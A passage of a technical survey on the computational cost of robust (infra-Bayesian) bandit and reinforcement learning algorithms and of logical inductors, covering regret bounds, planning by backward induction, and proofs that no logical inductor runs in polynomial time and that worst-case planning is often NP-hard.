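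In return, the learner gives up competing with the arm that would have done best in hindsight, which isn't always achievable anyway. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite a family of multi-step problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also point out that several hypotheses, some more specific than others, may be true of the same environment. A learner with low regret on all of them earns nearly as much as the most favourable one guarantees, so it benefits if the environment is better than the worst case.

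### Balls, equations and tangents

Kosoy and Pathak work mainly with a linear version of the problem. The arms fill a ball, which in one dimension is an interval and in two dimensions a disc, and the outcomes fill another ball. The reward for arm x and outcome y is a · x + b · y, where the learner knows a and b. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations,

Cy + Bx + d = 0,

and it constrains only the average outcome. When the learner plays x, the adversary may use any distribution over the outcome ball whose mean y solves the equations.

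Suppose an arm is a number x between −1 and 1, and an outcome is a point (y₁, y₂) in the disc of radius 1. The reward is y₁ + ½y₂, and the true hypothesis is y₁ = x/2. The average outcome then lies on a vertical line through the disc, and the adversary can put it anywhere on that line. The worst point is the bottom one, so the value of arm x is

x/2 − ½√(1 − x²/4).

This is −0.933 at x = −1, −0.5 at x = 0 and 0.067 at x = 1, and it increases throughout. The best arm is therefore x = 1, V\* is 0.067, and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is a total reward of 67. A learner that always plays x = 0 may earn −500, for a regret of 567. If the adversary always picks the top of the line, the same learner earns 500 and has a regret of −433.

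The learner doesn't yet know that the slope is ½, but it can find out by playing x = 1 many times, since the average of y₁ approaches 0.5 whatever the adversary does. The average of y₂ may never converge, but that doesn't matter because the benchmark already uses the worst case for y₂.

The method becomes unreliable when the line only just touches the disc. A vertical line at y₁ = 0.5 reaches 0.866 above and below the centre, and at 0.51 it still reaches 0.860. At 0.99 it reaches 0.141, and at 1 it touches the disc at a single point. Near the edge, a learner that misjudges the line's position by 0.01 can therefore be wrong about the worst outcome by 14 times as much. Kosoy and Pathak exclude such hypotheses with a cutoff S, a number above 0 and at most 1. For any point p that solves the equations but lies outside the ball, they require

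distance from p to the ball ≥ S · distance from p to the nearest allowed mean.

For a line at distance c from the centre of the disc, the largest S that satisfies this is √(1 − c²). It is 0.87 for c = 0.5 and 0.14 for c = 0.99, and no positive S works for a tangent.

It also matters that hypotheses are equations rather than inequalities. Kosoy proves a lower bound for a family of problems whose hypotheses approach the form "the average outcome lies on this side of a plane". In D dimensions, any learner's regret eventually grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.9 for D = 21 and approaches 1 as D increases. More computing time doesn't help, because the outcomes don't give the learner enough information.

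### The 2024 bound and its searches

Kosoy's thesis covers a broader class than the one with balls. The arms may form any closed and bounded set, the outcomes any such set that is also convex, and the equations may depend on the arm in any continuous way. The thesis gives an algorithm called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound", and proves that its regret after T rounds is at most on the order of

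(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √T + D_Z² · C,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The other quantities are:

- D_Z, the dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses;
- D_W, the number of independent equations in each hypothesis;
- S, the cutoff that keeps hypotheses away from tangency;
- R, the size of the largest hypothesis, which measures how badly scaled the equations are;
- C, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

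The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, so it holds even when there are infinitely many. If every hypothesis differs clearly enough from the others, in a sense Kosoy makes precise, the regret grows only logarithmically in T.

The √T can't be improved in general, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, which already had a proven matching lower bound. Kosoy shows that any bound of this form must also grow at least as fast as the cube root of R and roughly the square root of 1/S. The proved bound is proportional to both R and 1/S, so its dependence on them might be improvable.

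The constants are also large. Kosoy gives them explicitly for problems with finitely many outcomes. With D_Z = 2, D_W = 1, R = 2, S = 1, C = 2 and three possible outcomes, the bound under Kosoy's suggested settings exceeds 2T, the most any learner can lose in T rounds, until T passes 150 million. The theorem is therefore mainly informative about how regret grows.

IUCB keeps a *confidence set* of the hypotheses that the data haven't yet ruled out. It picks the hypothesis in this set whose best arm has the highest guaranteed reward, and plays that arm repeatedly. Suppose that in the disc example the learner knows only that y₁ = s · x for some slope s between −½ and ½. The most favourable hypotheses are s = ½, whose best arm is x = 1, and s = −½, whose best arm is x = −1. If the learner tries x = 1 and the true slope is −½, the average of y₁ approaches −0.5. The learner then discards every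 slope far from −½ and switches to x = −1.

This optimism works because the true hypothesis is very likely still in the confidence set, so the favoured hypothesis guarantees at least V\*. Either the learner earns about that much, or the outcomes are inconsistent with the favoured hypothesis and the set shrinks. Kosoy shows that the set can shrink only about D_Z² times, again ignoring logarithmic factors, before the remaining hypotheses are too similar for the difference to matter.

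Two searches in this procedure have no bound on their running time. To choose an arm, IUCB must find

the maximum over hypotheses in the confidence set, and over arms, of the minimum reward over allowed mean outcomes.

It does this only when the set changes, but after every round it must also check whether to stop playing the current arm. To check, it finds the hypothesis in the set that is furthest from agreeing with the average outcome so far. Finding the furthest point of a set is often much harder than finding the nearest, because many corners of the set can each be further away than the points around them. Even measuring the distance takes a search, because Kosoy defines it as a maximum over all arms and hypotheses. A learner could try a grid of hypotheses, but with ten parameters and 100 values for each, the grid has 10²⁰ points.

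Kosoy writes that the analysis "ignored computational complexity" and lists an efficient version of IUCB, or of some other low-regret algorithm, as future work. Two years later, Kosoy and Pathak partly addressed this with a polynomial-time learner for the linear case with balls.

### A market with one bettor per hypothesis

Appel and Kosoy prove bounds for a wider range of problems using a method called Estimations to Decisions (E2D), which splits each round into a prediction and a decision. They adapt it from earlier work on ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning.

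The predictions come from a betting market that resembles LIA's, and Appel and Kosoy credit work on logical induction as one of their inspirations. Each hypothesis has a bettor, which bets against the market's odds whenever they fall outside the hypothesis's credal set. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds keep violating it, its bettor keeps gaining on average. Its wealth can't exceed the fixed total, so the violations have to die out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses, however many rounds the learner plays. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 12.

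The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, which gains whenever rewards fall short of the market's predictions and so keeps overestimates small. Suppose a hypothesis guarantees that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market's prediction stays at 0.9. The learner is overestimating the reward, but the prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's bettor has no reason to bet against it.

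LIA searches for its prices by brute force, whereas this market can find its odds by minimising convex functions, which have no false low points for a search to get stuck in. The trouble is the number of bettors. When there are infinitely many hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy replace them with a finite list that comes within a distance ε of every hypothesis. For linear problems, they show that a list of length

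(4(1/S + 1) · R · D_Z / ε² + 1)^(D_Z)

is enough. With D_Z = 10, R = 4, S = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁴⁵ hypotheses. The error bound depends only on the logarithm of the list's length, which is about 104. A market that updated every bettor separately would need time proportional to the length itself.

To make a decision, E2D picks a probability for each action. It looks at the hypotheses that the market's prediction nearly satisfies for the actions it is likely to take. The learner can't rule these hypotheses out by taking those actions, so it needs to earn close to what each of them guarantees. E2D therefore chooses its probabilities to minimise the largest expected shortfall:

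minimise over action probabilities p the maximum, over weightings of the hypotheses, of (the hypothesis's guaranteed reward − the predicted reward under p),

where the weightings must keep the average distance between prediction and hypothesis below a threshold. Appel and Kosoy call the result of this calculation the fuzzy *decision-estimation coefficient*. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of the threshold, and the predictions are accurate enough, regret grows more slowly than T by some power of T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no learner can achieve that. This comes close to settling which problems a learner with unlimited computing time can learn at such a rate. But E2D has to solve the minimisation afresh every round, and the theorem sets no bound on the time this takes.

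For linear robust bandits, the bound for E2D improves on Kosoy's 2024 bound by replacing D_Z² with D_Z. Appel and Kosoy say their bounds are better than previous ones, "except that we do not address computational efficiency".

### Learning over many steps

They also apply E2D to robust reinforcement learning, in which the learner's actions affect the situation it faces next. In a *Markov decision process*, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a robust version, each state and action has a credal set of distributions over next states and rewards instead of a single distribution. The process has k states and m actions, and the learner plays T episodes of L steps each.

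E2D treats a whole policy, a rule for acting in every state at every step, as a single action. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Appel and Kosoy prove that E2D needs only one suitable policy each round, rather than a choice spread across many, but they don't bound the time it takes to find that policy.

The proof replaces every robust process with a simpler hypothesis. This substitute specifies one action in each state and sets only a lower bound on that action's expected reward plus a value for the next state. It places no constraints on the results of other actions. The substitute is true whenever the original hypothesis is true, and a learner with low regret on the substitute also has low regret on the original. This gives a regret of about L · √(k³ · m · T).

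The previous best bound, L² · (k · m · T²)^(1/3), comes from *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* by Tian and colleagues, which treats the same problem as a game against an opponent whose moves the learner doesn't see. This bound grows faster with T than the new one, and one of its factors of L comes only from a different reward scale. With the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds k⁷ · m, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

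Gelb (2025), in *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, an introduction to these models, also describes Tian and colleagues' algorithm as computationally efficient, so this class has a fast learner whose regret grows as T^(2/3). Gelb, like Appel and Kosoy, lists as an open question whether a polynomial-time learner can reduce this to √T. Appel and Kosoy note that one can if it sees the opponent's moves, but they consider that assumption unnatural when the "opponent" stands for parts of the world that the learner can't model. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak still listed efficient learners for Appel and Kosoy's setting as a goal for future work.

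### Planning backwards from the last step

Planning in a robust Markov decision process is much easier than learning if the adversary's options in one state don't depend on what it chooses in another. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for this case in 2005. Gelb gives an infra-Bayesian version that works backwards from the last step. For each state at each step, it finds the action with the lowest worst-case total loss from then to the end.

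In Gelb's example, a conservation group decides each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers. Local extinction is permanent, and if the group does nothing, the chance of it that year is between 8% and 20%, depending on how well connected the tigers' habitats are. Suppose, with costs invented for illustration, that protection costs 1 and reduces the chance to exactly 5%, while every year that ends without tigers costs 10.

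In the last year, protecting the tigers has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 · 10 = 1.5. Doing nothing has an expected loss of up to 0.2 · 10 = 2, so the group should protect them. In the year before, extinction brings a loss of 20, because it also affects the last year, and survival leads to the expected loss of 1.5. Protection then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.05 · 20 + 0.95 · 1.5, or about 3.4. Doing nothing has one of up to 0.2 · 20 + 0.8 · 1.5 = 5.2, so protection is again better. A group that assumed the lowest risk, 8%, would do nothing in the last year, because it would expect a loss of 0.8.

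The group has to check only the two ends of the range, because the expected loss changes in a straight line between them. The same is true of any credal set with a finite number of corners, since the worst distribution is always at a corner. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and 5 corners per credal set takes

100 · 1,000 · 10 · 5 · 1,000 = 5 billion

multiplications, or about five seconds at a billion a second. Credal sets with infinitely many corners are also manageable if there is a fast way to find the worst distribution in each.

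Offsets are unnecessary when the adversary chooses independently in each state. In the coin example, the adversary makes one choice between COPY and REVERSE HEADS for both sides of the coin, so the worst case on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. If the adversary could instead choose after the coin landed, the agent could plan for each side separately, and its best guaranteed reward would be 0.25. That guarantee also holds in the original problem, but there the agent can secure 0.5. Treating the adversary's choices as independent can therefore save computation, but it may make the agent too cautious. Without this simplification, finding the best worst-case plan is often NP-hard.

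A robust process can also replace an ordinary one that has too many states. Gelb merges groups of states and gives each merged state a credal set that covers everything that could happen next from any of its members. Any limit on a policy's losses in the smaller process then also holds in the full one. Gelb also proves that any infra-Bayesian hypothesis built from credal sets is equivalent to a robust process whose state the agent can't see directly, but this reverse conversion is less useful for computation. Each state in the construction contains a complete environment and the history so far, while the backward method requires a manageable list of states and an agent that knows which one it is in.

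### When there are only a few arms

For a robust bandit with a finite number of arms, Kosoy and Pathak note that the learner can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, instead of searching through hypotheses. Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm, plays arms with higher weights more often, and raises an arm's weight when it gives a high reward. Its total reward is close to that of the best single arm in hindsight. The arm with the best worst case would have averaged at least V\* per round whatever the adversary did, so Exp3 also does well against the benchmark T · V\*. With n arms, its regret grows roughly as √(n · T), and each round takes time proportional to n.

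The same method works for some problems with infinitely many arms. If the outcomes form a ball and the arms form a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions, Kosoy and Pathak show that playing an arm in the middle is never better than choosing a corner at random, so the learner can run Exp3 on the corners alone.

In most problems, though, the number of arms grows too fast. The town in Kosoy's traffic example has four light durations to set. If each could take 60 values, there would be about 13 million arms, and √(n · T) would be larger than T for the first 35,000 years of daily adjustments. IUCB's bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, because the learner can use what it finds out about the residents' trips under one setting of the lights to learn about all the others. But to use that information, IUCB has to search through the hypotheses.

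## Proofs that no logical inductor can be fast

LIA is slow, but a different algorithm might satisfy the same criterion and run faster. Some limits apply to every logical inductor. No program can calculate in advance how many days a logical inductor will need to become confident of a theorem, and the time needed to compute the prices for day n must eventually exceed every polynomial in n.

### The wait for a theorem has no computable bound

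A logical inductor's price for any theorem approaches $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long this takes. Suppose one could. Given any sentence and any margin, it would name a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1, provided the sentence is a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

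- a proof search, which goes through all possible proofs until one of them proves the sentence;
- a price search, which tries smaller and smaller margins and later and later days until it finds a price that is still too low after the named day.

Only the proof search succeeds for a theorem, and only the price search succeeds for any other sentence, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles at a value below $1. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence has a proof. No program can do that for arithmetic, so no program can compute the day.

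The proof relies on the prices of unprovable sentences staying below $1, which holds because a trader could exploit a price that approached $1. The trader could sell one share for at least 50 cents, another for at least 75 cents, another for at least 87.5 cents, and so on. If the sentence is true, these sales lose at most 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … cents, or $1 in total. But the deductive process never releases the sentence, so it is always false in some plausible world, where the trader keeps nearly a dollar for every share.

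This limit is measured in days, so a faster computer wouldn't remove it. It also applies outside markets. For example, a very simple reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards. Its wait for a proof has no computable bound either, because such a bound would also bound the proof's length.

The limit matters more for a logical inductor because its main attraction is that it can predict theorems before their proofs are found. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic can't prove this in general. For each n, the statement that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n can be proved by running the program, but this might take far more than n days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time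 program can write out.

Their theorem doesn't give the time by which the inductor will learn the pattern, and no computable formula could do so for every series. A series may consist of one theorem repeated forever, so such a formula would also give the time the inductor takes to believe that theorem.

### A sentence about its own price

The argument about computing time uses a series of sentences in which sentence n is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If a market's program computes its prices in polynomial time, a polynomial-time trader can run the same program to find the price of sentence n on day n, and so work out whether the sentence is true.

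- If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true. The trader buys a share and gains more than 50 cents.
- If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false. The trader sells a share and gains at least 50 cents.

The trader still obeys the rule that orders must depend continuously on prices. It works out the price before it writes its order, so the order is a fixed "buy one share" or "sell one share", which doesn't vary with the price and is therefore continuous.

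The trader also has to limit its risk. If it bet every day, open bets could accumulate while the deductive process caught up, and its possible losses would have no limit. It therefore makes one bet at a time and waits until it has checked that the deductive process has settled the last one. Garrabrant and colleagues use a suitable test in another of their proofs. On day n, the trader spends at most n steps for each day so far checking whether the sentences released by that day settle the bet. It treats the bet as open unless one of these checks finishes and shows that it has been settled. The test takes about n² steps. It may detect a settled bet late, but it never reports an open bet as settled.

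Every bet eventually closes, because sentence n can be proved or refuted in arithmetic by running the market's program. In the worst plausible world the trader is never down by more than 50 cents, and each closed bet adds at least 50 cents. The trader therefore exploits the market, so no polynomial-time market can be a logical inductor.

Two theorems in the 2016 paper lead to the same conclusion without a new trader. If the prices take polynomial time to compute, a polynomial-time program can write out, for each n, whichever is true of sentence n and its negation. Every sentence the program writes is a theorem, so the price of the nth one on day n must approach $1. The prices of a sentence and its negation must also approach a total of $1. So for all large n, the price of sentence n on day n must be close to $1 if the sentence is true and close to zero if it is false. This is a contradiction,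 because sentence n is true exactly when that price is below 50 cents.

The closest published version of this argument is a forum post, *the set of logical inductors is not convex*, which answers Sam Eisenstat's question about whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor. Suppose that one inductor, A, takes f(n) steps to price sentence n. The post constructs another inductor, B, that cannot be exploited by any trader whose running time is polynomial in f(n). Such traders can compute A's price, so B's price for sentence n must approach $1 or zero, whichever is correct, while A's price approaches 50 cents. If f(n) were a polynomial, A would have to resist the same traders as B, so its price would have to approach both 50 cents and the correct value, which is impossible. The average of A and B is not a logical inductor because its price is near 75 cents for the true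 sentences and near 25 cents for the false ones, so a trader that buys at 75 and sells at 25 gains about 25 cents a share.

The argument also rules out a market that is fast on infinitely many days but slow on the rest. A trader can run the market's program for at most n³ steps on day n and bet only if the program finishes. If it finished on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would have no limit. The same is true of every other fixed power of n, so a logical inductor's running time must exceed each of them on all but finitely many days.

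Sentences about ordinary programs, which are more likely to matter in practice than sentences about their own prices, lead to the same result. Suppose a market takes about n³ steps on day n. By the time hierarchy theorem, there is a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each n, that some program can answer in n⁵ steps but no program can answer in n³. A polynomial-time trader can work out the answers, so if the market is a logical inductor, its day-n price for the sentence "the answer to question n is yes" must approach $1 when the answer is yes and $0 when it is no. A program could then answer the questions in about n³ steps by running the market and rounding its prices, with a table to correct the finitely many early mistakes, which would contradict the theorem.

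### Why a slower market survives

A true logical inductor doesn't lose money on these sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for sentence n on day n approaches 50 cents, or 80 cents if the sentence says its price is below 80 cents. They compare this to a person whose friend owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely this claim is: "At ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% sure of this claim." The surer the person becomes, the less likely the claim is to be true, and vice versa. The person therefore ends up so close to 80% sure that they can't tell whether the scanner will show them above or below it.

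The inductor's price likewise gets so close to the threshold that no polynomial-time trader can predict which side it will fall on. An approximate price is easy to compute, since 50 cents is nearly right for every large n, but the final digits, which determine whether the sentence is true, are hard to compute. Rounding the prices wouldn't produce a fast inductor, because the rounded prices form a new market with its own sequence of sentences about its own prices, and a trader that can compute the rounded prices can exploit that market.

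LIA runs each trader that has joined for the trader's full time limit before setting the day's prices, so a trader that runs LIA will run out of time before LIA finishes. More generally, if no trader in some class can exploit a logical inductor, its prices must take more time to compute than those traders have.

The proof that no logical inductor runs in polynomial time leaves open whether one could be much faster than LIA. A running time of n^(log₂ log₂ n) also outgrows every polynomial, and the argument doesn't rule out a logical inductor that fast. On day 20 it would take about 560 steps, whereas LIA might have some 10¹²⁰ lists of prices to search. At a billion steps a second, day 1,000 would take about nine seconds and day 1,000,000 about 2.5 billion years.

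### Stalling does not help

A slow learner can pass some tests of efficiency by stalling, but stalling can't produce a fast logical inductor. A market could run LIA in the background for a polynomial number of steps each day and post the latest prices it had finished computing. Each sentence's price would approach the same limit as in LIA, but the market would run in polynomial time, so it can't be a logical inductor.

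On day n, when the trader bets on sentence n, the background computation has reached only a much earlier day of LIA, and that day's price list probably doesn't include sentence n. If it doesn't, the price defaults to zero, which makes the sentence true, so the trader gets a share for free and later collects a dollar. Because the stalling market is behind every day and the gap grows, its losses never stop, whereas a stalling learner loses a fixed amount once.

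### Renumbering the days

Renumbering the days changes these limits on running time. If we read a logical inductor only on days 2^(2ⁿ), even exponential-time traders can't exploit the readings. The argument about sentence n then applies to those traders too, so for every constant c, the nth reading must take more than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. This is consistent with the earlier limit, since the tenth reading falls on day 2¹⁰²⁴, whereas 2^(cn) is only 2¹⁰⁰ when c and n are both 10.

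The theorem holds in only one direction. Suppose a market posts excellent prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) and prices every sentence at zero on all other days. The prices on days 2^(2ⁿ) may resist exponential-time traders, but the full sequence of prices doesn't converge. The guarantee doesn't cover the days in between.

A better measure than steps per day would be the total number of steps an algorithm takes before a particular trader stops making money from it. Renumbering the days doesn't change this total, but the definition of a logical inductor sets no limit on it.

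### Any finite period can be wrong

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that altering a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, and it would still satisfy the criterion. In finitely many days, a trader can buy and sell only finitely many shares, so the altered days can change its total profit by only a finite amount. If the trader's later orders depend on the prices from those days, its program can include a copy of the original prices.

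No test of a program over a finite period can therefore show that it is, or isn't, a logical inductor. The limits on speed don't constrain any finite period either. A logical inductor could post prices almost instantly for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days, because the proof shows only that it must be slow on all but finitely many days. But the definition wouldn't require those early prices to be any good. A particular algorithm may have stronger guarantees than the definition requires. LIA, for example, limits how much each trader can ever make.

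The definition also excludes some beliefs that seem better than any inductor's. Over time, an inductor's prices approach a final set of probabilities, which are consistent and give every theorem probability 1. Appel showed in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a trader could exploit a market that posted these final probabilities as its prices every day.

Appel uses a tree of unprovable sentences that branches in two at each level, with exactly one true sentence on every level. Level 10 has 1,024 sentences, and their prices must add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than a tenth of a cent. Each day the trader sells the shares it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence in the tree. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and never risks more than that. For $1 it can buy at least 1,024 shares of the cheapest sentence on level 10, and these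 would be worth $1,024 if the sentence were true. Deeper levels offer larger possible gains, so the trader's best plausible outcome has no upper limit. (A comment beneath the post points out that some of Appel's sentences imply others and suggests a different tree that avoids this.)

Appel thinks this may mean the criterion is too strong, and suggests two ways to weaken it. One is to ignore gains in worlds with probability zero. The other is to require a trader's wealth to grow and stay high, since the trader in the example is usually $1 down and only occasionally holds shares with a huge possible value. The same commenter argues that the second change wouldn't be enough, because a trader could buy shares in a chain of ever less likely sentences, spending 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on. If the trader held all the shares and the sentences all turned out to be true, each purchase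 would pay at least a dollar.

Forum commenters disagree about how troubling the result is. One describes unpublished work on a weaker criterion that allows constant prices but, roughly speaking, admits no new computable reasoners that work with every deductive process. A reasoner can fail the logical induction criterion without having bad beliefs, so the proof that every polynomial-time market fails it doesn't show that every fast reasoner must have bad beliefs about the questions people care about.

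### Fixed points and equilibria

LIA's search for prices is also hard because MarketMaker must find a point that a continuous map leaves almost unmoved. Computer scientists have studied such searches mainly through games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly a random one, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an approximate equilibrium, a player can gain only a little this way. Every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, but finding one may take a long time.

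PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding an equilibrium in a two-player game. It can also be defined by a problem about a network of arrows, too large to write out, in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. Given a point where a path starts, the task is to find another point where some path starts or ends. Such a point must exist, but the path from the given one may be exponentially long. As *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) explains, even approximate equilibria of two-player games are PPAD-hard to find if the permitted error shrinks as any fixed inverse power of the number of moves. Most researchers believe that PPAD-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

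MarketMaker's search is at least as hard, because a trader can turn any two-player game into a set of orders. Each move of each player has its own sentence, and the sentence's price represents the probability of that move. To prove that equilibria exist, John Nash used a formula that raises the probability of every move that would do better than the player's current mixture, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If p is a move's current probability and F is its new one, a trader can order F − p shares of the move's sentence, with an adjustment for prices that don't add up to 1. Trading rules allow all the arithmetic this requires, including division by numbers that are at least 1.

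The market then has to set prices at which these orders gain almost nothing. If the orders can gain at most a millionth of a dollar in any world, F and p can't differ by more than a thousandth for any move, so the prices are close to an equilibrium. A method that always found MarketMaker's prices in polynomial time would therefore find approximate equilibria in polynomial time.

This hardness applies directly to MarketMaker, but only in the worst case. LIA's list includes traders that place such orders, but other traders may trade the same sentences and change the problem. The hardness doesn't apply to every logical inductor, because another algorithm might set its prices without solving this problem for every possible set of orders.

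### Calibration and combined bets

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events that it calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, study weak calibration, a smoothed version in which a small change in a forecast changes its score only slightly. Suppose a forecaster could achieve weak calibration for d possible outcomes, whatever happened, with an average error that shrinks as some fixed power of ε, the precision of the scoring, and a total running time over all rounds that is polynomial in d and 1/ε. Hazan and Kakade prove that randomised algorithms could then solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

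In the proof, the forecaster predicts the moves of two players who respond to its forecasts. In the game of matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose the forecaster gives each player a 70% chance of showing heads. The player who wants a match responds with heads, and the other responds with tails. If the forecaster repeats this forecast, it will be badly wrong about the player who always shows tails. The forecast consistent with the players' responses is a 50% chance of heads for each, which is the game's equilibrium.

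In general, a well-calibrated forecaster must announce something close to an equilibrium in most rounds, so an algorithm can find one by picking a round at random. This requires high precision. For a game with 10 moves per player, ε must be about one ten-billionth before one of the theorem's error terms falls to 0.1. But 1/ε only has to grow polynomially with the number of moves, so a fast forecaster would still give a fast way to find equilibria.

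Calibration is also closely linked to correlated equilibria, in which players may follow a shared random signal. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) cites this link as one reason for studying how hard such equilibria are to compute.

Hazan and Kakade's theorem applies to logical inductors only by analogy, because it concerns forecasters that become calibrated at a guaranteed rate, and a logical inductor has no such rate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an inductor prices infinitely many sentences near 80 cents, and the proportion of those sentences that are true settles down, then it settles near 80%. But the proportion may never settle. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true if that block's digit of π is even and all false if it is odd, and the digit is too hard to compute in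 time. A price of 50 cents is then right for each sentence, yet after a long true block, nearly all of the sentences priced at 50 cents are true. An inductor with a guaranteed rate of weak calibration would face Hazan and Kakade's obstacle if its guarantee covered outcomes that depend on its prices.

Computing prices is hard in another way for markets that sell bets on combinations of events. Suppose a market prices every joint outcome of its events above zero and keeps all its prices consistent. A bet built with "and", "or" and "not" then has a price of zero exactly when no joint outcome satisfies it. Checking whether the price is zero therefore solves the satisfiability problem, so computing these prices is NP-hard.

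Logical inductors avoid this problem because their prices don't have to be consistent on any particular day. The prices only have to become consistent in the limit, and approximately consistent on patterns that a fast program can write out. For example, a fast program might list groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true sentences in each group. If n is large, the prices of the nth group must add up to nearly $3 by day n, even if working out which three are true would take far longer.

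## Proofs that worst-case planning and learning are often NP-hard

Kosoy and Pathak prove hardness results for infra-Bayesian learners on problems of finite size, whereas the proofs that no logical inductor can be fast concern its behaviour over infinitely many days. They start with a linear robust bandit in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls. They have a polynomial-time learner for this case, and they change one feature of it at a time. Most of their results concern planning, which here means finding the arm with the best worst case under a known hypothesis.

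| Arms | Outcomes | Equations | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | linear | polynomial time |
| simplex | ball | linear | polynomial time |
| cube or other polytope | ball | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | simplex | linear | NP-hard |
| ball | ball | arm multiplies outcome | NP-hard |

A *polytope* is a shape with flat sides, such as a cube. A *simplex* is a polytope with the fewest corners its dimension allows, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron.

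### Why a simplex of arms stays easy

When the arms form a polytope, one of its corners is always a best arm. If an arm lies halfway between two others, the adversary can respond with the average of its worst outcomes for those two, because this average also solves the equations and lies in the ball. Since the reward is linear, the halfway arm is worth at most the average of the other two.

A planner therefore only has to compare the corners. In 50 dimensions, a simplex has 51 corners and a cube has 2⁵⁰. A ball has infinitely many boundary points to compare, but the efficient algorithm relies on the single quadratic inequality that describes it.

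### Enemies in two rooms

Suppose a host has n guests, and m pairs of them are enemies. The host wants to divide the guests between two rooms so that as many enemy pairs as possible are separated. This is the maximum cut problem, MAX-CUT, which is NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak's proof turns any instance of this problem into a robust bandit whose arms form a cube.

An arm gives each guest i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. At a corner of the cube every number is −1 or 1, so the corner assigns each guest to a room. An outcome has one number for each pair of enemies and an extra number s, and together these are the coordinates of a point in a ball of radius 1. The reward is s. Under the hypothesis, the average outcome for enemies i and j is

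(xᵢ − xⱼ) / 4m,

and the adversary may choose any s that keeps the point in the ball.

The adversary lowers s until the point reaches the surface. Enemies in the same room have equal numbers, so their coordinate is 0. Enemies in different rooms have numbers that differ by 2, so their coordinate is 1/(2m) or −1/(2m), and its square is 1/(4m²). If the corner separates k pairs, the squares add up to k/(4m²), and Pythagoras's theorem gives the arm's value as

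−√(1 − k/(4m²)).

Each extra pair of separated enemies raises this value, so the best corner is the best way to divide the guests.

Suppose five guests sit at a round table, and each is an enemy of both neighbours. Putting everyone in one room is worth −1, separating two pairs of enemies is worth −0.990, and separating four is worth −0.980. Separating all five pairs is impossible because the rooms would have to alternate around a table with an odd number of seats.

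An approximate planner would be enough to solve MAX-CUT. If it finds an arm within 1/(32m²) of the best, the host can move each guest's number to −1 or 1 without lowering the value. The result must be a largest cut, because the values for k and k + 1 separated pairs differ by at least 1/(8m²). Tangency does not cause the difficulty, since every party satisfies the cutoff S = ½.

### Outcomes in a simplex

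When each round has one of finitely many results, the average outcome is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such lists is a simplex. This setting is so common that the hardness result for simplexes is more troubling than the one for cubes of arms.

The proof uses MAX-CUT again, with each arm representing a shipping plan. Suppose m roads connect n towns. An arm specifies how much to ship along each road and in which direction, and the squares of these amounts add up to at most 1, so the arms fill a ball. An outcome has two non-negative numbers, pᵢ and qᵢ, for each town i, plus a remainder that brings the total to 1. Under the hypothesis, the average of pᵢ − qᵢ is a small constant γ times town i's net gain from the shipments. The reward is the sum of all the p's and q's.

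The adversary minimises this sum by setting the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ to zero in each town. The arm's value is therefore γ times the sum of the absolute values of the towns' net gains.

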